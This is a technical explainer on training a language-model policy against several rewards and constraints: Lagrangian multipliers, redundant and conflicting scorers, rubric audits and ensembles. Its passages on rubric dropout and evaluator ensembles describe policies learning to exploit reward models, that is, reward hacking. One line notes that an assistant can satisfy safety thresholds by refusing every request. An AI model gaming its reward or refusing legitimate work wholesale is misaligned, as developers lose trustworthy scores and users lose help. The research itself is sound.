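# Training a policy against several constraints: redundancy, conflict, gaps, and how to check for them

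## One policy trained on several rewards and constraints

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model writes responses, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is itself a model, which developers train on human judgments about pairs of responses. One scorer rarely covers everything developers want from an assistant, so they often use several at once, such as separate scorers for helpfulness, safety, correctness, length or format. A set of scorers can have faults that no single scorer has. Two scorers may measure the same thing, or they may conflict, so that the assistant can improve on one only by getting worse on the other. The whole set may also fail to specify some important behaviour.

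An assistant can be trained on two scores, helpfulness and safety. The method in *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains one model to estimate how helpful people would find a response and another to estimate how harmful it is. The same response can be rated both helpful and harmful. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues noted in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023) that a safety scorer may reward refusing requests that a helpfulness scorer rewards answering.

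### Four responses and their Pareto front

A policy is the system in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability for each prompt. A reward is a number that a scorer gives to a response, and r_i stands for the reward from scorer i. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the assistant has four possible answers, with these invented scores:

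| Response | What it does | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lists every reaction, with quantities | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | Declines and suggests reading the labels | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| C | Gives a vague warning | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| D | Names the mixtures to avoid and what to do after exposure | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Training works on the average of each r_i over prompts and the policy's responses, written E(r_i). A policy that always answers with A has averages (1.0, 0.2). One that picks A or B with equal probability has averages (0.6, 0.6), although no single response in the table has those scores.

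The simplest way to train on both rewards is to use a weighted sum, s = w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2, with weights that developers fix in advance. With weights of 0.5 each, D has the highest sum (0.65, against 0.60 for A and B and 0.55 for C). If the weights add up to 1, D has the highest sum only when the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.43 and 0.56. The highest is A above that range and B below it.

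We can compare some policies without choosing weights. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. D dominates C, but none of A, B and D dominates another, because in each pair one policy scores higher on one reward and lower on the other. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no available policy dominates. In a plot of safety against helpfulness, the front here is two line segments, from A to D and from D to B. The points along each segment are policies that mix the two responses at its ends. The coin toss between A and B is not on the front, because D is equally helpful and safer.

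That definition depends on which policies are available. If training never discovers D, the best policies found lie on the line from A to B, and that line looks like the front. Measures such as hypervolume, the area of score combinations that a set of policies matches or beats, have the same limitation.

### Thresholds and multipliers

Under a weighted sum, enough extra helpfulness can make up for any loss of safety. Developers who do not want that can impose a constraint, a requirement that the average of a reward reach a threshold b_i. Training then has to solve this problem:

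maximise E(r_1) − β·KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E(r_i) ≥ b_i for i = 2, …, n

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy, the model before this stage of training. KL(π‖π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge, and β sets its weight. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the helpfulness and harmlessness problem this way, except that it puts an upper bound on the average cost of harm. Reversing the sign of the cost turns this into a lower bound on safety.

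If the example requires an average safety of at least 0.6 and β is zero, the best policy gives D four times in five and A once in five. Its average safety is exactly 0.6 and its average helpfulness is 0.68, yet A has a safety score of only 0.2. The constraint permits this because it applies only to the average. Latham and Moharrami state explicitly in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) that such a guarantee does not cover individual prompts or responses.

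Latham and Moharrami also point out that a threshold on a reward needs the reward to have a fixed zero. A reward model fitted to comparisons learns only the differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every reward for that prompt changes none of the comparisons, but it can change whether the average reward reaches the threshold b_i. One remedy is to require a certain improvement over the reference policy. In a test on pairs of responses from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, they maximised safety while requiring a minimum average helpfulness score, set 70% of the way from the reference policy's average to the highest average the candidate responses allowed. On the training data, average helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648, almost exactly the threshold, and average safety rose from −1.90 to −1.60. These scores come from the fitted reward models, not from people, and mean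 little except relative to the reference policy.

The usual way to solve the constrained problem is to fold the constraints into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes out for a single harm constraint. For several constraints it reads:

L(π, λ) = E(r_1) + Σ λ_i·(E(r_i) − b_i) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Each λ_i is a multiplier, a weight of zero or more on constraint i. Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and for the multipliers that make this maximum as small as possible. If the policy misses a threshold, the bracket is negative and a larger multiplier lowers L, so the search pushes the multiplier up. If the policy clears the threshold with room to spare, the search pushes it down. The slope of L in λ_i is just E(r_i) − b_i, and a step of size α against that slope gives the multiplier update that Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering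 Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, use for their Lagrangian runs:

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + α·(b_i − average r_i))

The average comes from the current batch of responses. A multiplier therefore works like a weight in a weighted sum, except that training sets its value. In the example with β = 0, the right value is 0.8. A and D then have the same combined score (1.0 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.16), so the best policy can mix them.

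Implementations vary in the details. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, updates the logarithm of λ, so the multiplier stays positive without the max. It also estimates the average cost with a moving average and divides the combined loss by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't inflate the policy's updates.

### The form of the optimal policy

For any fixed multipliers the best policy has an exact formula. Write R = r_1 + Σ λ_i·r_i for the combined reward. The policy that maximises the Lagrangian is

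π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where y is a response, x a prompt, and Z(x) the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. The proof is short. Inserting this π_λ into the definition of the KL divergence gives, for every policy π and each prompt,

E(R) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_λ)

The left side is the training objective, up to a constant. Only the last term on the right depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical policies, so the maximum is at π = π_λ.

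This reduces the constrained problem to a search for the right multipliers. Latham and Moharrami show that the best multipliers yield the best permitted policy if at least one policy clears every threshold with room to spare. Their result assumes that the policy can take any form and that the averages are exact. Neither is true of a neural network in training, so for language models the formula describes a policy that training aims for but may not reach.

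In the example, suppose the reference policy gives each of the four responses a probability of one quarter, and β is 0.1. The reference policy averages 0.61 on safety, so it already meets the threshold of 0.6. With λ = 0, training on helpfulness alone raises the probability of A to 97%, and average safety drops to 0.21. One multiplier update with α = 0.5 raises λ to 0.19, and further updates keep raising it. At λ = 1, the policy would give D 53% of the time, A and B 20% each, and C 7%. Average safety would then be 0.65, which is above the threshold, so λ would fall. It settles near 0.93, where safety averages 0.60 and helpfulness 0.64. Without the KL penalty, helpfulness could reach 0.68 under the same constraint.

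The formula also implies that the odds between two responses depend only on their odds under the reference policy and the difference between their combined rewards. If the combined rewards are equal, training doesn't change the odds. A response that has zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, whatever its rewards.

### The covariance law

The optimal policy describes where training ends. Developers also need to know what a single step does to each reward, since a step that raises the combined score can lower one of its parts. Lu and Jiang answer this with a covariance law. Let s be the combined score and take a small step of size η, meaning the step that best trades a higher average s against distance from the current policy. Then, for any reward r_m,

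change in E(r_m) = η·Cov(r_m, s) + terms of order η²

For a given prompt, the covariance Cov(r_m, s) is the average of (r_m − mean of r_m) × (s − mean of s) over the current policy's responses. It is positive if responses with a high combined score s also tend to have a high r_m. The law then averages this covariance over prompts.

The derivation needs only the exponential formula, with the current policy in the place of the reference and 1/η in the place of β. The step multiplies the probability of each response by exp(ηs) and divides by the average of exp(ηs), so the new average of r_m is E(r_m·exp(ηs)) / E(exp(ηs)). Subtracting the old average leaves

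change in E(r_m) = Cov(r_m, exp(ηs)) / E(exp(ηs))

which is exact for a step of any size. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) uses an identity of this kind to prove that a related update never lowers its own reward. For small η, exp(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs. The constant 1 has no covariance with anything, the denominator is close to 1, and η·Cov(r_m, s) remains.

If s is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one part for each reward:

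Cov(r_m, s) = Σ w_j·Cov(r_m, r_j)

A reward's own weight raises its average through the term w_m·Var(r_m), and each other weight raises or lowers that average depending on the covariance between the two rewards. When the four responses are again equally likely, helpfulness has a variance of 0.080, safety has a variance of 0.083, and their covariance is −0.079. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, the law predicts that a step of 0.1 raises average helpfulness by 0.0033 and lowers average safety by 0.0031. Calculating the new probabilities exactly gives the same changes to four decimal places.

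These covariances depend on the policy as well as the rewards. For a policy that splits its answers evenly between C and D, the covariance of helpfulness and safety is slightly positive (+0.002), because D is better than C on both. Lu and Jiang conclude that the sign can flip during a run, and they use this to explain why accuracy rose and then fell in some of their experiments while other rewards kept improving.

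The Price equation is a similar law from evolutionary biology. It divides the change in a population's average trait into a part due to changing frequencies and a part due to changes in the trait itself. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies it to learning algorithms. When the scorers are fixed, each response's reward stays the same, so only the part due to frequencies remains, which is a covariance. The trait can be anything measurable, so the law also covers behaviour that no scorer rates. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses this more general question with a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common.

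Real updates differ from the idealised step. Algorithms change the network's probabilities indirectly, through its parameters, and they clip large changes. Lu and Jiang prove that a predicted improvement survives clipping if the clipping removes little enough of the update. The optimiser also rescales each parameter's share of the step. The covariance is therefore good evidence of whether a reward will rise or fall next, but weaker evidence of how much.

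Many current algorithms replace the raw score with a group-relative advantage. They sample a group of responses to one prompt, subtract the group's average score from each response's score, and usually divide by the group's standard deviation. A reward that is the same for every response in the group therefore has no effect on the update.

### Redundancy, conflict and gaps

Constraints are redundant if their rewards rise and fall together, so that one adds little or nothing to the others. In the extreme case, a reward r_3 equals a·r_2 plus a constant, with a > 0. Its covariance with any other reward is a times that of r_2, and adding it with weight w_3 has the same effect as raising the weight on r_2 by a·w_3. The extra scorer adds no information but changes the balance between the rewards. If developers add a second safety scorer that agrees perfectly with the first and give all three scorers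 equal weight, helpfulness drops from half of the total weight to a third, and the winning response changes from D to B, the refusal. In the constrained version, if two such copies have equivalent thresholds, their separate multipliers are undetermined, because only the sum λ_2 + a·λ_3 affects the policy. The size of one copy's multiplier is therefore a poor measure of how demanding that constraint is.

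Constraints conflict if improving one always makes another worse. On the front between A and D, more safety always means less helpfulness. Whether a policy can still meet both constraints depends on the thresholds. A policy can average at least 0.6 on both rewards, because D alone does. No policy can average at least 0.7 on both, because the two averages would have to add up to at least 1.4, and the highest possible total is D's 1.3. The two shortfalls therefore always add up to at least 0.1. If both rewards have multipliers, the sum of the multipliers grows by at least 0.1·α with every update and never settles.

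A negative covariance between two rewards is evidence that they conflict, but not proof. When the policy gives each of the four responses with equal probability, helpfulness and safety have a clearly negative covariance, but moving to D would improve both averages. Whether two rewards conflict in the strict sense depends on the Pareto front, and the covariance describes only the neighbourhood of the current policy.

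A set of constraints is under-determined if policies that behave differently in important ways satisfy it equally well. If two versions of D have identical scores but one invents a source for its advice, the exponential formula implies that training leaves the odds between them exactly as they were in the reference policy. The optimisation problem still has a single best solution when β is above zero, so there is no mathematical sign of a gap, even though those odds come from the reference policy rather than the developers' constraints.

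Training can still change unscored behaviour, though, when that behaviour happens to covary with the score. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small language models write lists of invented syllables or numbers, and rewarded each list according to how probable a judge model found it. The judge had been instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. No list contained the animal's name, and no score concerned animals. Yet in 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, the trained model's preference shifted towards the judge's animal, compared with a run whose judge preferred a different one. Kim and Choi trace the shift to a covariance between the judge's standardised scores and how much each list's probability rises as the trained model's preference moves. When they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges,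 the effect disappeared. The effect was small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animal names by a few per cent, but it shows directly that leaving a behaviour unscored does not guarantee that training will leave it unchanged.

All three faults concern relations, either among the rewards or between the whole set and the behaviour developers care about. A single badly designed reward is a different problem. *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, an OpenAI post from December 2016, gave an early account of it, describing an agent that pursued its reward at the expense of other measures of success. Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced a milder form with the language model GPT-2. They trained it on conversations to maximise one of two rewards, either similarity to a reference reply or a match with that reply's intent, and tracked an average of other measures of text quality.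 In both cases, quality rose with the reward at first, then fell as the reward kept rising. Removing a duplicate reward or relaxing a threshold would not have helped, because each run had only one reward.

A bad reward and a gap are the hardest problems to tell apart, because a reward that ignores something important could count as either. They differ in how the highest-scoring policies behave. If a set merely has a gap, some of the policies that fully satisfy it are good, and a further constraint can single them out. With a bad reward, the highest-scoring policies behave badly, so developers have to replace or cap the reward.

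## Finding constraints that measure the same thing

### What a duplicate changes

In the cleaning-products example, a duplicate safety scorer in the weighted sum made the refusal win. A duplicate helpfulness scorer makes training favour A, the answer that lists every reaction with quantities. When helpfulness and safety each have a weight of 1, D beats A by 1.3 to 1.2. With a second helpfulness scorer, also with a weight of 1, A beats D by 2.2 to 1.9.

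Under thresholds, the best policy stays the same. Requiring an average safety of at least 0.6 twice permits the same policies as requiring it once, and Latham and Moharrami show that only one of the permitted policies is best. The copies' multipliers, however, are determined only as a sum. To see what this does to training, we can insert the optimal policy for given multipliers back into the Lagrangian. The result is the dual function, which training minimises over the multipliers:

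g(λ) = β·E(log Z_λ(x)) − Σ λ_i·b_i

Its slope in λ_i is E(r_i) − b_i, with the average taken under the optimal policy π_λ. Its curvature is the rate at which that average changes when some multiplier λ_j rises. Raising λ_j by a small amount δ multiplies each response's probability by exp(δ·r_j/β), apart from the normalisation. This is the step from the covariance law, with r_j as the score and δ/β as the step size. E(r_i) therefore changes by (δ/β)·Cov(r_i, r_j), and

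∂²g/∂λ_i∂λ_j = (1/β)·Cov(r_i, r_j)

As before, the covariance is computed within each prompt and averaged over prompts. Along a direction u of the multipliers, the curvature is (1/β)·Var(Σ u_i·r_i). If r_2 and r_3 are copies, raising one multiplier and lowering the other by the same amount gives Var(r_2 − r_3) = 0, so the covariance matrix is singular. If their thresholds are also equal, g is constant in that direction. In the example with β = 0.1, the safety multiplier settled near 0.93. With two copies, any two non-negative multipliers that add up to 0.93 give the same policy. If one copy has a stricter threshold, its multiplier takes the whole 0.93 and the other's is zero.

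The formula also covers redundancy that pairwise correlations don't reveal. If r_4 is the average of two uncorrelated rewards r_2 and r_3 with equal variance, its correlation with each is only 0.71, but r_2 + r_3 − 2·r_4 is always zero. Latham and Moharrami's condition for strict curvature rules out any combination of constrained rewards that is constant across responses, including this one.

Two constraints that are nearly copies of each other have unique multipliers, but noise can easily change them. If the two rewards have equal variance and correlation ρ, the curvature for the sum of the multipliers is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the curvature for the split between them, or 39 times at ρ = 0.95. Sampling noise that barely changes the sum can therefore change the individual multipliers a lot.

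With k copies of a constraint, the total multiplier also moves k times as fast, because each copy adds α·(b − average r) at every update. In the example, safety has a variance of about 0.072 at the solution, which gives a curvature of 0.72. If the policy reaches its optimum between updates and α is 0.5, one update removes about 36% of the remaining error in the multiplier. With three copies, the update overshoots slightly. With six, it overshoots by more than the original error, so the multiplier keeps swinging around the right value. Dividing α by k prevents this. Latham and Moharrami's general bound on the curvature also grows in proportion to the number of constraints, which calls for smaller steps.

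### When copies create a conflict

Suppose a model answers maths questions. One reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and another gives 1 point for a short one. For every prompt, 10% of the current policy's answers are correct, 50% are short and 0.5% are both. Accuracy has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and its covariance with brevity is 0.005 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.045. With one brevity reward, the covariance of accuracy with the total score is 0.09 − 0.045 = 0.045, so a small training step raises accuracy. With three identical brevity rewards, that covariance is 0.09 − 3 × 0.045 = −0.045, so a small step lowers accuracy.

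The loss of accuracy from duplicate rewards can last. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the optimal policy is correct 14.4% of the time under one brevity reward and 4.9% of the time under three. Correctness and brevity are still compatible, because a correct short answer has the highest total score in both cases. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives such an answer more than 99% of the time under either one or three copies. But under three copies, accuracy has to fall before it rises. Correct short answers start out as 1 sample in 200, and a run that rarely samples them may never recover.

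The three copies might be a length penalty, a conciseness score and a criterion against repetition. If accuracy falls, developers could easily blame a trade-off between accuracy and brevity, when merging the three would have fixed the problem. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between reward models can also change when a training run should stop.

### Auditing the set

To start an audit, developers can sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy, score them with every scorer, subtract each scorer's average for that prompt, and correlate what remains. Subtracting the averages matters because two scorers may both give high scores on easy prompts and still disagree about which response to a given prompt is better. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) makes a similar distinction for errors. An error can change which response scores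 highest only if it varies between responses to the same prompt. Regressing each reward on all the others then detects combinations such as r_4 above.

Many scorers are now items in a rubric, a prompt-specific list of criteria that a judge model marks as met or not met. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Correlations are harder to estimate here because many verdicts don't vary. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that 52% to 81% of criteria had the same verdict for every response in a group. Such a criterion is inactive for the current policy but not necessarily redundant.

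The remove-one test is more direct. Developers drop one scorer, try to predict its scores from the others, and check whether the same responses still win within each group. If they can afford it, they retrain without the scorer. In a weighted sum, they have to transfer the dropped scorer's weight to its suspected copy. Otherwise, dropping the second helpfulness scorer changes the winner from A back to D, and a perfect duplicate looks indispensable. Under thresholds, they can drop a constraint, solve the problem again and see whether the new policy still meets the missing threshold. They should also remove scorers one at a time and repeat the test after each removal. Each of two copies looks dispensable while the other is there, and removing both deletes the requirement. (Dropping a whole objective to see whether the Pareto front changes is a related test for finished policies.)

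In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test with retraining, using a dataset in which most examples had at least seven criteria. They deleted one to three criteria at random, along with the reasoning attached to them, and retrained a reward model to predict which of two responses was better. Accuracy was 95.65% with the full rubrics and between 95.23% and 95.70% with criteria deleted. They conclude that a significant portion of the criteria is redundant. That may be true for choosing between two fixed responses, since one clear difference often decides the choice. Training a policy is a harder test, because the policy can drift towards responses that fail the missing criterion. Random deletion also doesn't identify which criteria are safe to remove.

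The rubrics that Yazdani and colleagues used for policy training appear to have less overlap. They predicted each criterion's verdict from the verdicts on the others with an average ROC-AUC of 65.8%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The judge could skip 10% of criteria at random, or 21% if it kept the most informative ones, and the group-relative advantages would still have a 95% correlation with those from the full rubric. Training with a random half of the criteria lowered the final policy's rate of satisfying criteria by 2.3 percentage points.

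Developers can group criteria by meaning to find duplicates before sampling any responses. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, computed a redundancy score from pairs of criteria with a text similarity of at least 0.8. When they damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight known ways, the score responded only to inserted duplicates. But criteria with similar text can conflict, as "under 200 words" and "over 200 words" do, and criteria with different text, such as "names a study" and "cites evidence", might get the same verdict every time. It is therefore better to use text and verdicts together. Yazdani and colleagues looked for dependence between verdicts that overall quality didn't explain. This dependence was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points more common than chance would predict among the most similarly worded pairs, and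 within 0.7 points of chance among the least similar.

Covariances can change sign during a run, so developers have to recompute the correlations as training changes the policy. In the cleaning-products example, the correlation between helpfulness and safety is −0.97 when all four responses are equally likely, but exactly +1 for a policy that gives only C and D. Developers who audited only the second policy would conclude that the two scorers were duplicates. If they then removed the safety scorer, nothing would stop the policy from later drifting towards A.

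### Weighting and dropping overlapping criteria

Developers can reduce the weight of overlapping criteria instead of deleting them all. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) first uses a language model to filter out criteria that substantially repeat others, then transforms the rest to remove their correlations and weights the transformed criteria equally. The resulting weights on the original criteria are Σ^(−1/2) times a vector of ones, where Σ is the covariance matrix. Two near-copies that each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with all other criteria get a weight of about 0.71 each. Together they count about 1.41 times as much as a single criterion instead of twice as much, so the method only partly corrects the double counting.

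Shen and colleagues tested the weights on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a benchmark for judge models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The judge identified the better response in 70.0% of pairs with equal weights and 73.3% with correlation-aware weights, a difference of about a dozen pairs. After a longer search for new criteria, accuracy fell to 66.3% with equal weights but barely changed, at 73.1%, with correlation-aware weights. One would expect this pattern if the longer search had added overlapping criteria.

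Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted share with Rubric Response Theory, which treats criteria like exam questions. Each criterion has a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with the quality of the response. A small network predicts both from the text, and the reward is the quality level that best explains a response's whole pattern of verdicts, given a prior on quality. On Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the share of criteria satisfied by 1.7 percentage points over the usual reward. On two other models the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each condition had only one training run.

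The method also assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known. Duplicates break that assumption, so the calculation counts one verdict as two separate pieces of evidence. Developers still have to deal with duplicates before using the method.

Overlap causes a different problem when a policy learns to exploit the rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by deleting a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They deleted the same criteria for all responses to a prompt so that the scores stayed comparable. To detect exploitation, they had both the training judge and a stronger judge grade responses on benchmarks outside the training data. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's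 score kept rising to 72%. Dropping about half of the criteria reduced the decline. It raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine, and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

Duplicates make this kind of dropout less effective. If r criteria express the same requirement and each is deleted independently with probability f, the requirement disappears only with probability f^r. At f = 0.5, that is 50% for a single criterion and 12.5% for three copies. Block Dropout, a variant from the same work, groups criteria with similar text and deletes each group as a whole. It got higher scores from the stronger judge than independent deletion did in both domains and at all three model sizes, but each condition was run only once.

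Yang and colleagues also checked the grouping on stored verdicts. For each deleted criterion, they found the surviving criterion whose verdicts correlated most with its own. Deleting whole groups cut the average correlation from 0.41 to 0.07. But they built the groups for this check from the verdicts, so the text-based groups used in training probably reduced the correlation less.

Dropout doesn't correct the extra weight given to duplicated requirements. Yang and colleagues show that, before division by the group's standard deviation, this random deletion only rescales the expected advantage, so a requirement with three copies still counts three times on average.

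### Keeping overlap on purpose

In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that when a language model writes criteria in several roles, such as user, domain expert and educator, similar criteria from different roles can be a sign of importance. They use five roles and delete only exact repeats. When they had a language model merge overlapping criteria instead, judging accuracy fell by 5 to 15 percentage points on the benchmark RewardBench-2 and by 8 to 14.6 points on JudgeBench.

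This is weak evidence for keeping duplicates, because the merging step also removed criteria that conflicted with each other. One model plays all five roles, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Repeating one prompt helped less than using different roles. With the smallest model, five runs of one generic prompt scored 43.9% on RewardBench-2, while the five roles scored 51.2%.

Reward-model ensembles offer a better argument. In an ensemble, several models score the same quality and training uses a combined score, often the average. A response that exploits one model's mistake gains little if the other models don't share it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles outperformed single reward models, and that members with different pretraining seeds helped more than members that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Some exploitation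 still remained because all the members had similar error patterns. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical account of both the benefit and its limit. Averaging provably helps when the members' errors are unbiased, but models fine-tuned from the same base can share mistakes that averaging doesn't remove.

Afrin and Shihab put a number on the loss. If J judges make errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

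J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

independent judges. In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, no number of additional judges would be worth more than 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better, because they measured errors against another learned judge. Any noise in that judge's scores looks exactly like an error that all four share.

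Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect the judges' shared errors from their scores alone. If every judge overrates confident answers by the same amount, the scores are identical to those accurate judges would give if the confident answers really were better. A high correlation in the audit may therefore mean that two scorers are both right or that they have the same flaw. To distinguish the two, developers need an outside check, such as human labels or a program that verifies answers.

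Imperfect ensembles can still help. Afrin and Shihab had judges choose from up to 32 answers that a small model gave to each of 120 school maths problems. The average of five judges selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). More elaborate rules, including weights based on the covariance of the errors, did not reliably select more correct answers than the plain average. The test covered one task and a model that got only 3% of its attempts right, so the size of the gain may differ for other tasks and models.

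Developers can keep this benefit without the extra weight by averaging overlapping scorers into one reward before combining it with the others. If they average the two helpfulness scorers and give the result a weight of 1, D again scores higher than A, 1.3 to 1.2. In the constrained version, the averaged reward has one threshold and one multiplier.

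## Testing whether the constraints can be met together

Scorers that are not duplicates may favour different responses for three possible reasons, each with a different remedy. The rewards may be negatively correlated only in the current policy's samples, in which case further training can still improve both. There may be a real trade-off along the Pareto front, and developers then have to decide how much of one reward to give up for the other. Or the thresholds may be too high for any policy to meet, so developers have to lower them or change the rewards.

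### Thresholds that no policy can meet

In the cleaning-products example, suppose developers raise both thresholds to 0.8. A policy can meet either threshold alone, because A averages 1.0 on helpfulness and B averages 1.0 on safety. Meeting both requires the two averages to total at least 1.6, but no policy can exceed D's total of 1.3. The sum of the multipliers therefore grows by at least 0.3α with every update.

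With α = 0.5, the weights add up to at least 150 after 1,000 updates. A third reward with a fixed weight of 1, such as one for brevity, then has less than 1% of the total weight. The KL penalty also restrains the policy much less. If β is 0.1, a scoring error that adds 0.01 to both of a response's scores multiplies the odds of that response by e^15, or about 3 million.

In an exact calculation with these values of α and β, the policy settles at giving D about 93% of the time and A about 7%, the mixture with the smallest sum of squared shortfalls. Average scores can therefore be stable even when the thresholds can't all be met. A neural network may not settle like this, because its updates grow as the multipliers grow.

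A general test for impossible thresholds uses weights of zero or more that add up to 1. If the highest weighted average of the rewards that any policy can reach is below the same weighted average of the thresholds, no policy can meet them all. With equal weights in the example, the highest average is D's 0.65, which is below the thresholds' average of 0.8. Because policies can mix responses, every impossible combination of thresholds fails this test for some set of weights, but not necessarily for equal weights. For example, thresholds of 0.65 on both rewards pass with equal weights. They fail with weights of 5/9 on helpfulness and 4/9 on safety, because the highest weighted average is then 0.644. This is also the highest threshold that a policy can meet on both rewards, by giving A one time in nine and D otherwise.

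For a language model, nobody knows the true maximum. A training run gives only a lower estimate of it, so a run that falls short is evidence, but not proof, that the thresholds can't be met together.

Thresholds may also be impossible to meet only in some situations. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, give the example of a car that starts so close to an obstacle, and so fast, that it will crash however it brakes. They gave every starting state its own multiplier, predicted by a neural network, and proved that the multiplier grows without limit where no policy is safe. A multiplier of zero indicates that the policy meets the constraint with room to spare, and a finite positive one indicates that it only just meets it. In practice, they had to choose a cutoff above which a multiplier counts as infinite. A multiplier can also become very large because the policy takes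 a long time to learn a behaviour that is possible.

### An early demonstration

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained a video-game character to reach a goal. The character also had to look at a marker at least 90% of the time, and to stay off lava and avoid running out of energy at least 99% of the time.

They first tried subtracting a weighted penalty for each violated requirement from the main reward. They tested seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, which took 7 training runs for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for three. With only the marker requirement, every weight led to a policy that met it, and many of these also did well at the main task. With the lava requirement added, only 2 of the 49 runs met both and performed well. With all three requirements, none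 of the 343 runs did.

A failed weight search is poor evidence that constraints are incompatible. Roy and colleagues later used multipliers and two further remedies to train a character that reached the goal while meeting all three requirements, as well as a speed limit and a rule about staying on the ground. The comparison somewhat favours the multipliers, because those runs lasted 10 million steps, compared with 3 million in the weight search.

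Multipliers can also destabilise training. To simulate a behaviour that takes a long time to discover, Roy and colleagues required the character never to touch the ground, which was impossible. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced this with a feasible constraint for the last 2.5 million. By then the multiplier had grown so large that the error of the critic, the network that estimates future rewards, diverged and performance collapsed.

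Their remedy was to normalise the multipliers:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a_0) + Σ exp(z_j))

Training adjusts the numbers z_k, a_0 is a constant, and the main reward gets whatever weight remains when the multipliers are subtracted from 1. One constraint can still dominate, but the size of the updates stays bounded, and learning remained stable through the same test. Normalising doesn't make an impossible constraint possible, however. Because a multiplier can no longer grow past 1, developers can't detect an impossible constraint by seeing its multiplier grow without limit, so they have to watch the shortfall itself.

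In another experiment, the character had to satisfy five constraints at once, each of which it had managed separately. It learned to satisfy all five but failed entirely at its main task, navigation. No threshold applied to navigation, and the character would have had to violate some constraints for a while to make progress on it. Similarly, an assistant could meet its safety thresholds by refusing every request.

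Roy and colleagues therefore added a constraint that the character reach its goal in 99% of episodes. With it, the character satisfied the other constraints and completed the task. Learning was faster when they also used this constraint's multiplier to weight the main reward whenever the multiplier was larger than the usual weight. They call this a bootstrap constraint. The main reward gives credit for every step towards the goal, while the success constraint registers only arrival. The bootstrap constraint also worked on a much larger map with four behavioural constraints, although training took up to 50 million steps and the character had to reach the goal in only 80% of episodes.

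*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (2022) describes similar remedies. Its multipliers and the weight on the main reward add up to 1, and the multipliers start to change only after the robot has succeeded in more than 60% of its last 100 episodes.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, carried the normalised multipliers over to group-relative advantages and a driving model with 3 billion parameters. They required 99% compliance with each of three rules: cause no collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction. These are the results on real test scenes:

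| Planner | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% |
| Model after constrained training | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% |
| Rule-based planner with privileged information | 94.4% | 98.8% | 100% |

Training improved all three rates but brought none of them to 99%. On harder, synthetic scenes, the trained model's rates were between 83% and 90%. No planner in the comparison met all three thresholds, so it is unclear whether meeting all three was impossible on these scenes or the training was inadequate.

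### Checks before training

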